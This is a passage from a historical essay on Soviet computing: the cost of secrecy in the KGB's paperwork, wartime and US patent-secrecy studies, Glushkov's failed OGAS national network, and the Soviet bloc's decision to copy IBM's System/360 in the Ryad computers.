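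*Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison, 2013) describes how Soviet officials tracked a secret document from typing to burning. The typist recorded how many copies existed and where each one went. The sender's and recipient's offices each entered it in a ledger. Two officials signed each inventory, so that neither could hide a loss alone, and two more signed a certificate when a document was burned. The ledgers, inventories and certificates were also secret, so clerks had to track them too. When a KGB department in Lithuania got a new head in June 1965, he took over about 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of correspondence ledgers.

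Nobody recorded how many hours the Lithuanian KGB spent keeping track of secrets, so Harrison used its archived paperwork as an indirect measure and estimated that at least a third of it was devoted to that task. The Hoover Institution in California holds the archive on microfilm, with an electronic catalogue that describes every file. Harrison set aside the case files on individuals and sorted the remaining 3,433 management files by key words in their descriptions.

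| | 1940–1953 | 1954–1982 | 1983–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management files | 1,992 | 1,003 | 438 |
| Share on fighting armed resistance | 76% | 8% | 2% |
| Share on keeping track of secrets | 8% | 34% | 71% |
| Share on police work | 8% | 20% | 8% |

He relies on the middle column because it covers the long peaceful period after Stalin. The 71 percent for the last years probably reflects which ledgers happened to survive. Clerks seem to have burned most old ledgers, but 249 from 1984 and 1985 survived. If clerks routinely burned ledgers in earlier years too, the true share for 1954 to 1982 was higher than 34 percent.

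For comparison, Harrison calculated that in 2010 the three American departments that classify most secrets spent $5.7 billion on protecting them, or 3.1 percent of the $184.6 billion that their staff and related activities cost. The Soviet share is about eleven times as large. The comparison is rough because the Soviet figure is a share of surviving files and the American one is a share of spending decades later. Applying the Soviet figure to all Soviet administration would also require assuming that the KGB was not much more secretive than other bodies, which Harrison considers a strong assumption. The files show that secrecy took up a great deal of one agency's paperwork, but not how much it burdened a computer institute.

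Fear of punishment also hindered Soviet administration in ways that counting files does not measure. In 1947 a new law set long prison terms for disclosing a secret, even by accident. *Costing secrecy* (Harrison, 2015) describes the effect on the labor camps, whose locations were secret. A commander could not order food or draw money from the state bank without revealing that his camp existed. Business went on because everybody worked around the law. Officials in Moscow discussed solutions for years, but nobody would take responsibility for approving one.

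Computer designers outside the closed institutes had different problems. Gerovitch names missile defense, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles as the three programs whose demands left little room for civilian computing. The state could have set those priorities openly, but secrecy added to the damage by keeping other people from using what military engineers had learned. A later model of Kartsev's radar computer, the M-4M, worked at military sites from 1967 to 1981 and was ten times as powerful as its civilian contemporaries, according to Malinovsky. An engineer in 1960 who wanted a computer to run a chemical plant would have faced a problem much like Burtsev's, since he too needed to collect signals from many instruments, calculate and respond in time, but he could not have looked up how the M-40 did it.

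Even military designers seem to have worked largely apart. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, control computers arose almost simultaneously in several branches of the defense industry, each answering to a different customer. In 2011 the museum published a history of the control computers that various ministries built between 1956 and 1987. Much of its data, supplied by the designers, had not been published before.

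Some knowledge did pass from secret projects to open ones. The same institute built the M-40 and the BESM-6, and both had interrupt systems, so Lebedev's team could presumably apply what it had learned on the first machine to the second, though interrupts were not secret in the West. Secrecy would have done the most harm where nobody moved between closed and open projects.

### Evidence from other countries

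Outside the Soviet Union, economists have measured what happened when wars cut scientists and inventors off from each other's work.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the First World War, which split science into an Allied camp and a Central camp around Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted Central scientists. They collected publications from 1900 to 1930 in 160 leading journals, Nobel nominations, the text of 2.5 million American patents and a worldwide census of university scientists.

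The split did interrupt the flow of ideas. The share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of domestic work. Scientists kept citing the other camp's prewar papers as before, which suggests they did not know about the new work. If they had been avoiding enemy names on principle, they would have dropped the old papers too.

The economists then compared scientists who had depended on the best foreign research before the war with those who had depended on domestic research. For example, the output of American biochemists, who had relied heavily on German work, fell by about 30 percent after 1914 compared with that of American biologists, who had not. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The effect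 was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the most cited 1 percent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out other wartime disruptions as explanations. The result held when they compared scientists only with others in the same camp and field in the same year, and when they left out chemists, whom governments had recruited to make poison gas. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the affected scientists had not died in unusual numbers. The 30 percent is a relative figure for university science and does not mean that American science as a whole shrank by that much.

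The study by Iaria and colleagues fits Soviet computing only in part. Soviet engineers had translations of most Western books on computers, but they rarely met the people who wrote them. Kartsev's son recalled that his father read scientific English easily but had only one lucky chance to speak it, when two Arabs sat near them in a café. The closer parallel may lie inside the country, where civilian designers could read much of IBM's published work but none of the best Soviet military work. If the very best research matters as much as Iaria and colleagues found, being cut off from that military work was a serious loss.

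*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines secrecy within the United States. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret. Inventors could not appeal, and disobeying carried up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders, including on radar, codes and synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

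Reviewers picked the important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross used the fact that the secrecy orders all ended together, which meant that a patent filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He compared how often later patents cited the secret patents at all with how often they cited patents of the same type and year that reviewers had considered but not made secret. Among inventors without government research contracts, the secret patents of 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than the comparison patents. Those of 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, as one would expect if reviewers had chosen the more important inventions and secrecy had been too brief to suppress them. The drop in citations came mainly from patents that others filed three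 or four years later, and then faded, so secrecy prevented some follow-up inventions but the original ideas survived.

A firm whose wartime applications in some field had all come under secrecy orders was also roughly 27 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the decade after the war than a firm with almost no orders. The drop was largest among small firms. Gross cannot fully exclude that some of them kept inventing but stopped filing patents.

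The orders kept the inventions secret, as the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents stayed rare in books and other patents until 1945, then became much more common. Governments considering secrecy for advanced AI research would face the same tradeoff between protection and follow-up work.

Gross found no harm to citations for firms that held government research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, so knowledge still moved within their network. That resembles the Soviet pattern, in which secrecy mainly harmed people outside the military network. But the size of the American effect can't be applied to the Soviet case. American secrecy orders lasted five years at most for nearly all inventions, whereas Soviet secrecy had no fixed end. The American patent fields with the most orders also kept growing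 quickly after the war.

Kartsev once got a design released. In 1973 his institute finished the M-10, built in absolute secrecy for the missile-attack warning system. It did 20 to 30 million operations a second, and no Soviet computer was faster until the early 1980s. Military leaders objected, but he won permission to publish its technical documents and looked for scientists who needed such a machine. Physicists used it to simulate the collapse of a plasma, a calculation that Malinovsky says the American CDC 7600 could not do, and they published results in 1979. The warning system itself stayed secret until *Pravda* wrote about it in April 1990.

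## The planned national computer network, 1959 to 1982

In the autumn of 1959, an army colonel named Anatoly Kitov proposed that the Ministry of Defense join its computer centers into one network that civilians would routinely share. The network would solve military problems and process data for the economy. Benjamin Peters (2012) writes in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that Kitov appears to have been the first person in the world to propose a nationwide computer network for civilian use.

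Kitov co-wrote the 1955 article that defended cybernetics. He had found Norbert Wiener's book in 1952 in the secret library of the bureau that built the Strela. He won over his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and they recruited Sergei Sobolev, deputy director of the atomic energy institute, as the third author. The journal's editors agreed to print the article if the Party gave permission. Party officials replied that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but not overnight, and asked the three men to give public talks first, which they did for two years.

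The philosopher Ernest Kolman, who had long denounced mathematicians for ideological errors, defended cybernetics in the same issue. He had argued in a 1954 lecture that the capitalists would hardly pay for institutes and international congresses on nonsense. The Academy of Sciences set up a cybernetics council in 1959, and the Party program of 1961 listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Geneticists and other scholars whose fields had suffered under Stalin resumed work under names such as "biological cybernetics".

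Kitov first wrote to Khrushchev in January 1959 about the need for more computers, and the Central Committee approved a resolution to speed up production. His second report, the "Red Book", contained the network plan and criticized the Defense Ministry for falling behind the Americans. The Central Committee sent the report to the ministry, which appointed a commission of about 30 generals and officers to judge it. The marshal who headed the commission attended none of its sessions.

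Isaev, an engineer on Kitov's staff, attended the hearings and describes them in *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov* (2009). Nobody could read the report, and commission members quoted fragments to attack them. They accused Kitov of careerism, of disgracing the ministry and of leaving no place in his plan for the leading role of the Party. In 1960 he lost his Party membership and his post. Isaev admired Kitov and was writing almost fifty years later, but Malinovsky gives the same outcome.

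Kitov put the plan and the criticism in one document, so it is hard to tell which led to his dismissal. The ministry had its own reasons to dislike the plan, though. In the mid-1960s, civilian economists asked it to let civilians use the network it was building for itself. The ministry replied that the military got all the money it asked for and the economists got nothing: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Gerovitch quotes this exchange in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

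### Glushkov's design

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician, directed the computing center in Kiev that had grown out of Lebedev's laboratory. He knew what had happened to Kitov, who later worked as his deputy in Moscow. In November 1962 Keldysh took him to see Aleksei Kosygin, then a deputy prime minister, who liked Glushkov's idea of a computerized system for managing the economy. The government made Glushkov chairman of a commission to prepare it. He could question any minister, or sit in a corner of the Gosplan chairman's office and watch him make decisions. He said he visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963. He found that the statistics and planning agencies were still using mechanical calculators designed in 1939.

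Some economists proposed a few large computing centers where officials would bring problems and collect answers. Glushkov wanted to transmit the data instead. His system later became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system". P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes three tiers: a center in Moscow, up to 200 centers in other major cities, and up to 20,000 local terminals at economically important sites. In Glushkov's own account, the first draft had nearly 100 city centers, joined by fast links, and about 20,000 smaller points at large enterprises and ministries. Some of these points would also serve small enterprises.

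The local points would process economic data and pass it up the network. An official anywhere would be able to look up a figure in the system's data bank after an automatic identity check, and an operator would be able to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto a tape in Moscow. Glushkov also designed mathematical models that would use this steady flow of data to help manage the economy.

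Glushkov also wanted the plan to include electronic money. Keldysh approved the rest of the plan but warned that this idea would only stir up controversy. Glushkov removed it, since the models could work without it, and wrote to the Central Committee about it separately. The committee discussed the letter several times but never passed a resolution.

Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion rubles over three five-year plans. He calculated that the first 5 billion would pay for themselves within five years and that the whole program would bring in at least 100 billion over fifteen. He told Kosygin that the program would be harder than the space and nuclear programs combined, because it involved industry, trade, planning and administration all at once.

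Most of what is known about the negotiations, including these figures, comes from recollections that Glushkov dictated in January 1982 while dying in a Moscow hospital. He was an interested party, and he suspected that the CIA had planted doubts about computers among Soviet leaders. His account of who objected is probably more reliable than his forecast of the returns.

### Eight years of review

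The commission kept the network and cut the entire economic part of the plan. The deleted pages were top secret, so Glushkov's institute could not keep a copy and was never able to reconstruct them.

Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Department, led the opposition. He argued that Lenin had founded the department and that it was already giving the government the information it needed. Glushkov called this demagogy. Starovsky also had an interest in opposing the new accounting system, since it would have let officials look up figures without going through his department.

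In November 1964 the government gave the project to Starovsky's department to rework. Its staff counted the documents that reached two remote regional offices, assumed 500 computer operations for each digit or letter, and concluded that each office needed a machine capable of 2,000 operations a second, enough for only about four characters a second. The Strela computer ran at that speed in 1953. Glushkov thought the result ridiculous. The department had measured the paperwork it already had, which was a poor guide to what a new system would collect.

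Another commission rejected the department's version, and in 1966 the task went to Gosplan. Two years later Gosplan drafted a decree under which each ministry would build its own system and the systems would somehow be merged at the end. Glushkov recalled that everyone was relieved.

Kosygin had meanwhile lost interest. Economists had convinced him that their reform would cost no more than the paper the decree was printed on, far less than Glushkov's proposal. They wanted to change the rules under which enterprises worked, while Glushkov wanted to give planners better information. The two proposals roughly match the incentive and knowledge explanations of Soviet failure, respectively.

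News that the Americans were building computer networks revived the project at the end of the 1960s. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a Politburo member, and begged him not to appoint a commission, but Kirilenko appointed one, with Glushkov as deputy chairman. Glushkov concentrated on who would run the system. The leaders of the bomb and rocket programs could take any problem to a particular member of the Politburo. Glushkov had no such patron, so he asked for a new state committee on government administration, with ten to fifteen existing institutes under it. Every member of the commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

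The Politburo took up the proposal on October 1, 1970, according to a passage from Peters's later book that was posted on the website MetaFilter in 2016. Neither Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, nor Kosygin, by then prime minister, attended. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm in Minsk where a computer played music when a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate its poultry farms before it considered a system for the whole government.

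The members then adopted a counterproposal to create a department inside the State Committee for Science and Technology, which could not give orders to ministries, instead of a new committee. The government would build a network of computing centers without the economic models. Mikhail Suslov, who was presiding, conceded that the Politburo might be making a mistake but thought the full plan too revolutionary to carry out at the time.

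Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin that the Party's Central Committee would use the new state committee to check on Kosygin's economic decisions. If so, a dispute between the Party apparatus and the government had turned Kosygin, the project's first sponsor, against it. Kirilenko offered Glushkov a senior post in the weakened scheme. Glushkov refused, saying that nobody could build even a simple rocket from that position, but he agreed to supervise the science at the scheme's main institute.

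In the following years he had to lobby to keep the word OGAS in Party resolutions. *Pravda* published his article on the program in December 1981, and he died the next month.

### What the ministries built

The ministries built separate systems, as Gosplan had suggested. Some of these worked. In 1965 Glushkov sent 15 people to a television factory in Lvov, whose director had promised his full support, and within two years they had a working management system there. His institute then designed a general version for machine and instrument factories, and a government decree made it the basis of 600 systems in nine defense ministries. According to Glushkov's account in Malinovsky's book, only one ministry standardized to any great extent, and ministries that already had their own systems did not want to change.

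Peters told an interviewer that by the 1980s OGAS had become a patchwork of local factory systems that could not work together. A declassified CIA paper from the later 1980s describes similar problems inside enterprises. Staff usually had to re-enter the data for each operation, even when one operation followed directly from another. The paper concludes that computers had automated some existing practices without much changing how managers worked.

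### Gerovitch, Peters and the ARPANET

*InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) follows the network proposals through the Party and government agencies. Peters acknowledges in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that his book is based on a draft of Gerovitch's article, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

Gerovitch emphasizes a contradiction in the project. According to a passage quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), the reformers hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Officials who expected computers to take over some of their decisions delayed the reform with reviews and reorganizations. Once economic reform faded, nobody had a clear use for the network.

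Peters puts more weight on competition among institutions. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, he describes "mutinous ministries" that could resist reform because they were free to pursue their own interest in the status quo. In his account the hierarchy was weaker than it looked, whereas in Gerovitch's it successfully defended itself. The Politburo's 1970 decision fits both accounts, because it removed the network's main purpose and put the network under a body that could not make the ministries connect to it.

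Peters compares OGAS with the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. Its builders made the first connection, between the University of California, Los Angeles and Stanford, on October 29, 1969, according to Gizmodo. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for the network. Peters writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists."

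According to the Baltic Worlds essay, the American research groups had also built incompatible systems, and in 1963 J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had to urge them to standardize. But they all depended on his office for money, and it wanted them connected. ARPA's network was at first meant only for sharing computing resources, so a group that joined gave up little authority. By contrast, a Soviet ministry that joined OGAS would have exposed its figures to Gosplan and other ministries.

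Reviewers have objected to the slogan. A review published by Furtherfield, an arts organization, calls the thesis "specious", and another in Technology and Society criticizes Peters for treating conflicts of interest as capitalist. That criticism seems fair, since Soviet ministries competed for budgets and control rather than customers, and could not go bankrupt.

A bigger problem with comparing the ARPANET and OGAS is that they had different purposes. The ARPANET connected a few research groups, while OGAS was supposed to help run an economy, which no American agency tried to do. The Soviet Academy of Sciences' network is a closer match to the ARPANET. It linked research institutes from 1978, about nine years after the ARPANET began.

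### Whether it could have worked

Yee (2017), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, notes that the book is not about networking technology. The book therefore cannot show that politics was the only obstacle to the network.

The Soviet Union was severely short of computers. In January 1970 it had 5,500 in operation, compared with 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Lithuania had nine in 1968. The economics institute that the government had set up in 1963 to develop computerized planning got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a high school. The institute's first network consisted of this slow machine and a BESM-6 in Leningrad. Even if most of Glushkov's 20,000 local points had needed only a terminal, the country could not have equipped them quickly. Money might eventually have solved this problem, and much of the 20 billion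 rubles was presumably for that.

Soviet engineers could probably have built the communications on a small scale. Glushkov's center in Kiev had processed data sent from a research ship in the Atlantic, and the M-40 computer had worked with distant equipment by radio. A reviewer in Times Higher Education calls the OGAS design rigid and almost the opposite of the American network, which cut messages into small packets that could take different routes. A rigid network could still have carried statistics but would have been harder to adapt to new uses.

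Unreliable information was a harder problem. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, an article about Gerovitch's book on cybernetics, reports that officials forged or exaggerated figures to please their superiors. A manager needed the signatures of 60 bureaucrats to produce a flat iron. Faster transmission would not have stopped false reporting, because the people entering the figures would still have had targets to meet. It also could not have given Moscow the local knowledge that Hayek thought statistics always leave out.

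It was also unclear what planners would do with more data. The American economist Kenneth Arrow said in 1962 that nobody had worked out how to make good use of the mass of economic data the Soviets were already collecting.

A smaller network for exchanging data between ministries could probably have worked by the late 1970s if someone had made them use common standards. The full OGAS probably could not have run the economy as Glushkov hoped, even with the Politburo's support. Suslov's compromise therefore seems less foolish than Glushkov thought, since it dropped the models, the least proven part of the plan. But the models were also the main reason for having a network, and without them no ministry had much to gain by joining.

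### One program without one will

Formally, the project was highly centralized. A deputy prime minister ordered it, a single commission planned it, and the Politburo decided its fate. But the statistical department, Gosplan, the Finance Ministry and the armed forces each had their own interests, and several of them got to rewrite or judge a plan that would have reduced their power. In missile defense one designer had been responsible for the result, but OGAS needed many ministries to give up control of their data, and a ministry could damage the system by refusing.

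Lebedev's computer had beaten the Strela in a direct test. The ministries' rivalry over OGAS produced no such test, because a factory manager could not choose a better network than the one his ministry provided. A government that announces a single national AI program may likewise be grouping several agencies' programs under one name.

American officials made this mistake about the Soviet Union. CIA analysts reported in the early 1960s that Soviet policymakers had taken up cybernetics on an unprecedented scale. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, wrote that if the United States kept neglecting the field, "we are finished". In 1964 the CIA reported that architects were drawing up plans for the center of the automated economic system in Moscow. The economics institute was then working in a few crowded rooms. Two years later the agency counted 350 computer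 centers that might become nodes of a national network. Such centers rarely had more than one machine, and none was linked to a network.

Gerovitch thinks the analysts confused the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians with government policy. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel to examine the threat, and it was much more skeptical. One member, Herbert Simon, recalled that the panel called the CIA's account "a fairy story". Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, after leaving office, to look for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

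## The decision to copy IBM, 1966 to 1978

Most Soviet computers of the mid-1960s could not run one another's programs, so the ministries would have had trouble working together even if they had accepted Glushkov's network. Twenty-six institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their accessories, and more than thirty plants worked at least partly on making them. At least thirteen models were in production or about to enter it. The BESM-6 stored text in six-bit units and the Minsk-32 in seven-bit units. These details come from Victor Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. He was not a neutral source, since he designed one of the first Soviet machines modeled on IBM's and later led the program that built them.

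Even two machines of the same model often could not share programs, because users had to maintain their own computers and altered them in the process (Goodman, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, 1979). Memory was so small that a compiler could fill most of it, and programmers wrote mostly in machine code until the early 1970s. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most widely used Soviet machine for business data processing, ran for about 20 hours between failures, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), while American machines could run for several hundred. In September 1969 the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who headed the state commission on computing, told officials that Soviet software was where American software had been in about 1960.

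### What compatibility meant

IBM's customers had known similar trouble. Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360* describes how a firm that outgrew one IBM computer had to rewrite its programs for the next. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a range of small to very large machines that obeyed the same instructions and stored data in the same form. In Goodman's example, a small railroad yard tracks its rolling stock on a small computer. A larger yard could use the same program on a larger machine, and so could the small yard once it grew. IBM had built more than 35,000 of these computers by 1970.

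IBM managed this by separating a computer's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs depend on, from the circuits that carry out the instructions. In the smaller models, each instruction set off a stored sequence of simpler steps, a technique called microprogramming. A cheap machine could add two 32-bit numbers in four passes of eight bits each, while an expensive one could add them in a single pass and give the program the same answer.

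The main attraction for Soviet planners was the software. Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for System/360. A Soviet machine with the same architecture could in principle run them. Mathematicians at the Academy's Institute of Applied Mathematics also found that IBM's programs needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on the BESM-6.

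Soviet engineers had already tried to build their own range of compatible computers. Bashir Rameev, who had worked on the Strela, designed the Ural-11, Ural-14 and Ural-16 in Penza, and production began in 1965. The three were only partly compatible, hard to program and poorly suited to business data. Goodman doubts that the factory built more than 1,000 of them. Another ministry, which made industrial instruments, soon tried to use IBM's instructions in two of its own computers, but its circuits were not good enough.

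### A Soviet design, a European partner or IBM

The state plan for 1966 ordered the Ministry of Radio Industry to prepare a range of compatible computers, called Ryad ("row" or "series"), with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second. Mikhail Sulim, who ran the ministry's computing directorate, gave the job to Lebedev's institute. The institute's engineers were busy with the BESM-6 and produced a report of about fifty pages. Vladimir Levin, who took over the project in February 1967, writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that the engineers were skeptical of both IBM's design and the idea of compatibility.

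Lebedev explained his objection in comments that Levin requested that year. He thought large and small computers would solve different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. He wanted more minicomputers, and he wanted people to reach the most powerful machines through terminals. Lebedev was wrong about business users, who did need to move their programs as they grew. But Levin later conceded that networks combining minicomputers with large central machines worked better than the cumbersome ones his own side had built.

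Glushkov is usually listed with Lebedev as an opponent of copying, but the evidence for his opposition is weaker than the evidence for Lebedev's. In 1965 his institute in Kiev proposed its own computer, the Ukraine, but experts in Moscow were unenthusiastic because Kiev had too little production experience. Levin remembers Glushkov as too busy with control systems to take much interest in the new range. Glushkov did warn that some of the new machines would cost several times as much as a Minsk-32 of the same capacity.

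Much of the support for copying IBM came from programmers. In January 1967 a commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended following System/360 so that Soviet machines could use existing software. Przhijalkovskiy says practically everyone agreed and nobody proposed an alternative. Levin's account suggests less agreement. Sulim hoped to work with French companies, because President de Gaulle was steering France away from the United States, but the French never made a workable proposal. In December 1967 the government assigned the first models to teams in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow.

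Rameev, by then the deputy chief designer in charge of software, reopened the question in the late summer of 1969. He proposed switching to the System 4 range of the British firm ICL or a similar range from Siemens in West Germany. Sulim, now a deputy minister, supported him. According to an editor's note to Przhijalkovskiy's history, Lebedev also wanted a partnership with one of the two firms.

ICL and Siemens both built their ranges under license from the American company RCA, which had followed the architecture of IBM's System/360, so Rameev was not proposing a very different kind of computer. The main difference was in how the Soviet Union would get it. ICL and Siemens were ready to help, and their machines were available in the country, while the American embargo kept IBM from helping or supplying machines. Przhijalkovskiy and the other opponents of the switch answered that IBM's range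 was better developed, had more software and was becoming a world standard. They had also prepared a great many documents for it. Levin adds that the government did not provide the foreign currency for a European license in time, while Soviet bookshops were already selling translated IBM manuals.

In December 1969 the minister of radio industry, Valery Kalmykov, reviewed the choice of architecture with Keldysh, Lebedev, Dorodnitsyn and others, and the project kept IBM's. Rameev refused to continue and moved to the State Committee for Science and Technology. Sulim left to direct a research institute.

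The choice had probably been made before the December meeting. The chief designers of the participating countries had accepted IBM's architecture in January 1969. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Academy official leaked the decision around 1964. That date is hard to accept, since IBM announced System/360 only that year and the Soviet project began in 1966, but the report still supports the view that the meeting confirmed an existing course. Levin says Malinovsky makes too much of the 1969 dispute, which Levin calls a personal quarrel among a few people. Malinovsky had heard about it from Rameev, who lost the argument, and Levin was on the winning side.

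A European partner would have given Soviet engineers regular contact with people who had built such machines. Goodman considers personal contact a very effective way to transfer technology, and Soviet designers had little of it. But Levin points out that ICL and Siemens later fell steadily further behind IBM, so the Soviet Union might have tied itself to a weaker company.

### Copying without IBM's help

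Levin's colleagues used published material to work out how System/360 behaved. One studied the processors and another the connections to outside equipment, and they identified which documents they still needed. In 1970 programmers could travel to East Germany, which had an IBM computer they could experiment on. Levin says his institute started up its first System/360, a second-hand one, in 1971. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the Soviet Union had secretly acquired others in the mid-to-late 1960s. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concluded that technical information, some of it public and some confidential, had helped more than the machines.

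In the standard outside survey of the program, *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (ACM Computing Surveys, 1978), Goodman and Davis called the range "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. A year later, Goodman wrote more carefully that nobody had copied a major computer system down to interchangeable parts, and that the Soviet bloc had instead duplicated System/360's functions. Soviet engineers kept IBM's architecture and designed their own circuits for it.

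East German engineers came closest to a true copy. They took IBM equipment apart, measured it and analyzed its circuits, and needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach production prototypes. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on their ES-1040 without trouble, but Hungarian engineers could not get an IBM program to run on the Soviet ES-1020.

By then the project was international and had been renamed the Unified System of Electronic Computers (ES EVM, from its Russian initials), though many people still called it Ryad. The Soviet Union recruited Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland in 1968. East Germany was already copying System/360 on its own. Poland had a license from ICL and wanted to keep using it.

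Soviet teams designed the ES-1020, ES-1030, ES-1050 and ES-1060, from smallest to largest, and East Germany designed the ES-1040. Hungary based its ES-1010 on a French computer, and Czechoslovakia adapted a design of its own. Neither machine was fully compatible with the rest, so the bloc's standard had two political exceptions from the start. Bulgaria specialized in disk units and Poland in printers. Mikhail Rakovsky, the Gosplan official who chaired the intergovernmental commission, counted 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 plants.

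### Planned and actual output

An international commission tested the ES-1020 in 1971, but the Minsk factory made only a small batch before sending the design back for changes. Serial production of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 started in late 1972, more than two years behind schedule and nearly ten years after comparable production in the West. In May 1973 six of the seven planned models went on display in Moscow. The largest, the ES-1060, did not enter production until 1977.

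The CIA compared the original goals for four models with what they achieved by the mid-1970s. The memory figures are for typical installations.

| Model | Designed in | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Actual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
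| ES-1030 | Soviet Union | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

Rakovsky had said that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available in the five years to 1975. The CIA estimated that the bloc made about 1,700, or 10 to 15 percent of his figure, with annual output rising from 10 in 1971 to 886 in 1975. Goodman thought output might have been a third of the plan. Nobody published an official target, so the size of the shortfall depends on which hint one takes as the plan, but both estimates show a large one. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* puts production at about 5,000 in the five years after the first machines appeared.

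Shortages of integrated circuits held back production until 1973, and the armed forces had first choice of the better circuits. Workers did wiring by hand that Western factories had automated. Users of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 complained of overheating parts and frequent breakdowns in the disk drives and other peripherals. An ES-1020 cost an estimated 600,000 rubles, while a Minsk-32 with about the same computing power cost 320,000.

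The software also disappointed, although it had been the main reason for copying IBM. The operating systems worked, and from 1973 customers received compilers for Fortran, COBOL and other languages with their machines. But most of the programs people ran on the new computers in the mid-1970s were old Minsk-32 programs that had been laboriously rewritten. Many of IBM's programs suited American rather than Soviet institutions, or needed more memory than a Soviet installation had.

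The poor results support the incentive explanation, since IBM's customers had already shown the planners which design worked. Goodman writes that a factory's most important target might be the number of processors it built, followed by peripherals, with customer satisfaction far behind. East Germany complicates that argument. It also had a planned economy, but an American manufacturer that examined one of its ES-1040s reportedly found it highly reliable. The East Germans had better access to Western components, so supplies probably mattered as well as incentives.

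### A common standard and a permanent follower

The Unified System gave the Soviet bloc its first common standard for computers. By 1979 its machines made up about 72 percent of Soviet computers, according to Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Goodman writes that Soviet users could generally get disk storage and printers with Russian letters for the first time. Print runs of programming textbooks rose from about 10,000 copies to between 50,000 and 100,000. The program let several factories and countries produce machines that ran most of the same programs. Large production runs were not new, since Soviet factories had already built almost 2,900 of the older Minsk-32.

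Critics say the decision ended original Soviet design and made the lag permanent. Goodman judged that Soviet leaders had little choice but to see what the Americans did before taking their next step. The bloc's next range, Ryad-2, copied IBM's System/370, which had appeared in 1970. The first Ryad-2 machines came out in 1977 and 1978. The CIA estimated that the lag was about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected it to grow. It predicted that by the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using general-purpose computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

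Soviet designers were already following Western models before 1969, so the claim about original design needs qualifying. Goodman thinks that even the Ural range was probably a response to an earlier IBM series, though not a close copy. He rates most Soviet machines of the 1950s and 1960s as slower equivalents of Western ones, built years later. The argument that Lebedev's approach would have closed the gap rests largely on the BESM-6, which was fast but came without the business software that most new users needed. BESM-6 programmers did write several operating systems, however, so Levin goes too far when he says that nobody in the country would have seriously attempted original system software.

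Several domestic lines also continued, including the BESM-6. Lebedev's institute developed a series of supercomputers called Elbrus under Burtsev, who had worked on radar computers in the 1950s. Goodman saw the influence of an American Burroughs machine in the first Elbrus. The Urals seem to have gone out of production in the 1970s. The CIA estimated that the Unified System accounted for less than 20 percent of the value of Soviet computer output in 1975, and much of the rest was military and other specialized machines. Designers with military customers could therefore still follow their own ideas, but civilians who wanted a computer for accounts or planning had little other than the Unified System after production of the Minsk-32 ended in 1975.

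### One choice for every user

Many companies outside the Soviet bloc also adopted IBM's architecture. Goodman notes that RCA was the first and Japanese firms were the most successful. They hoped to win IBM's customers, who could switch to a cheaper or better machine without rewriting their programs. The Soviet government adopted the standard without that competition. Planners assigned suppliers to customers, so a factory that built a poor ES-1030 did not lose business to one that built a better machine.

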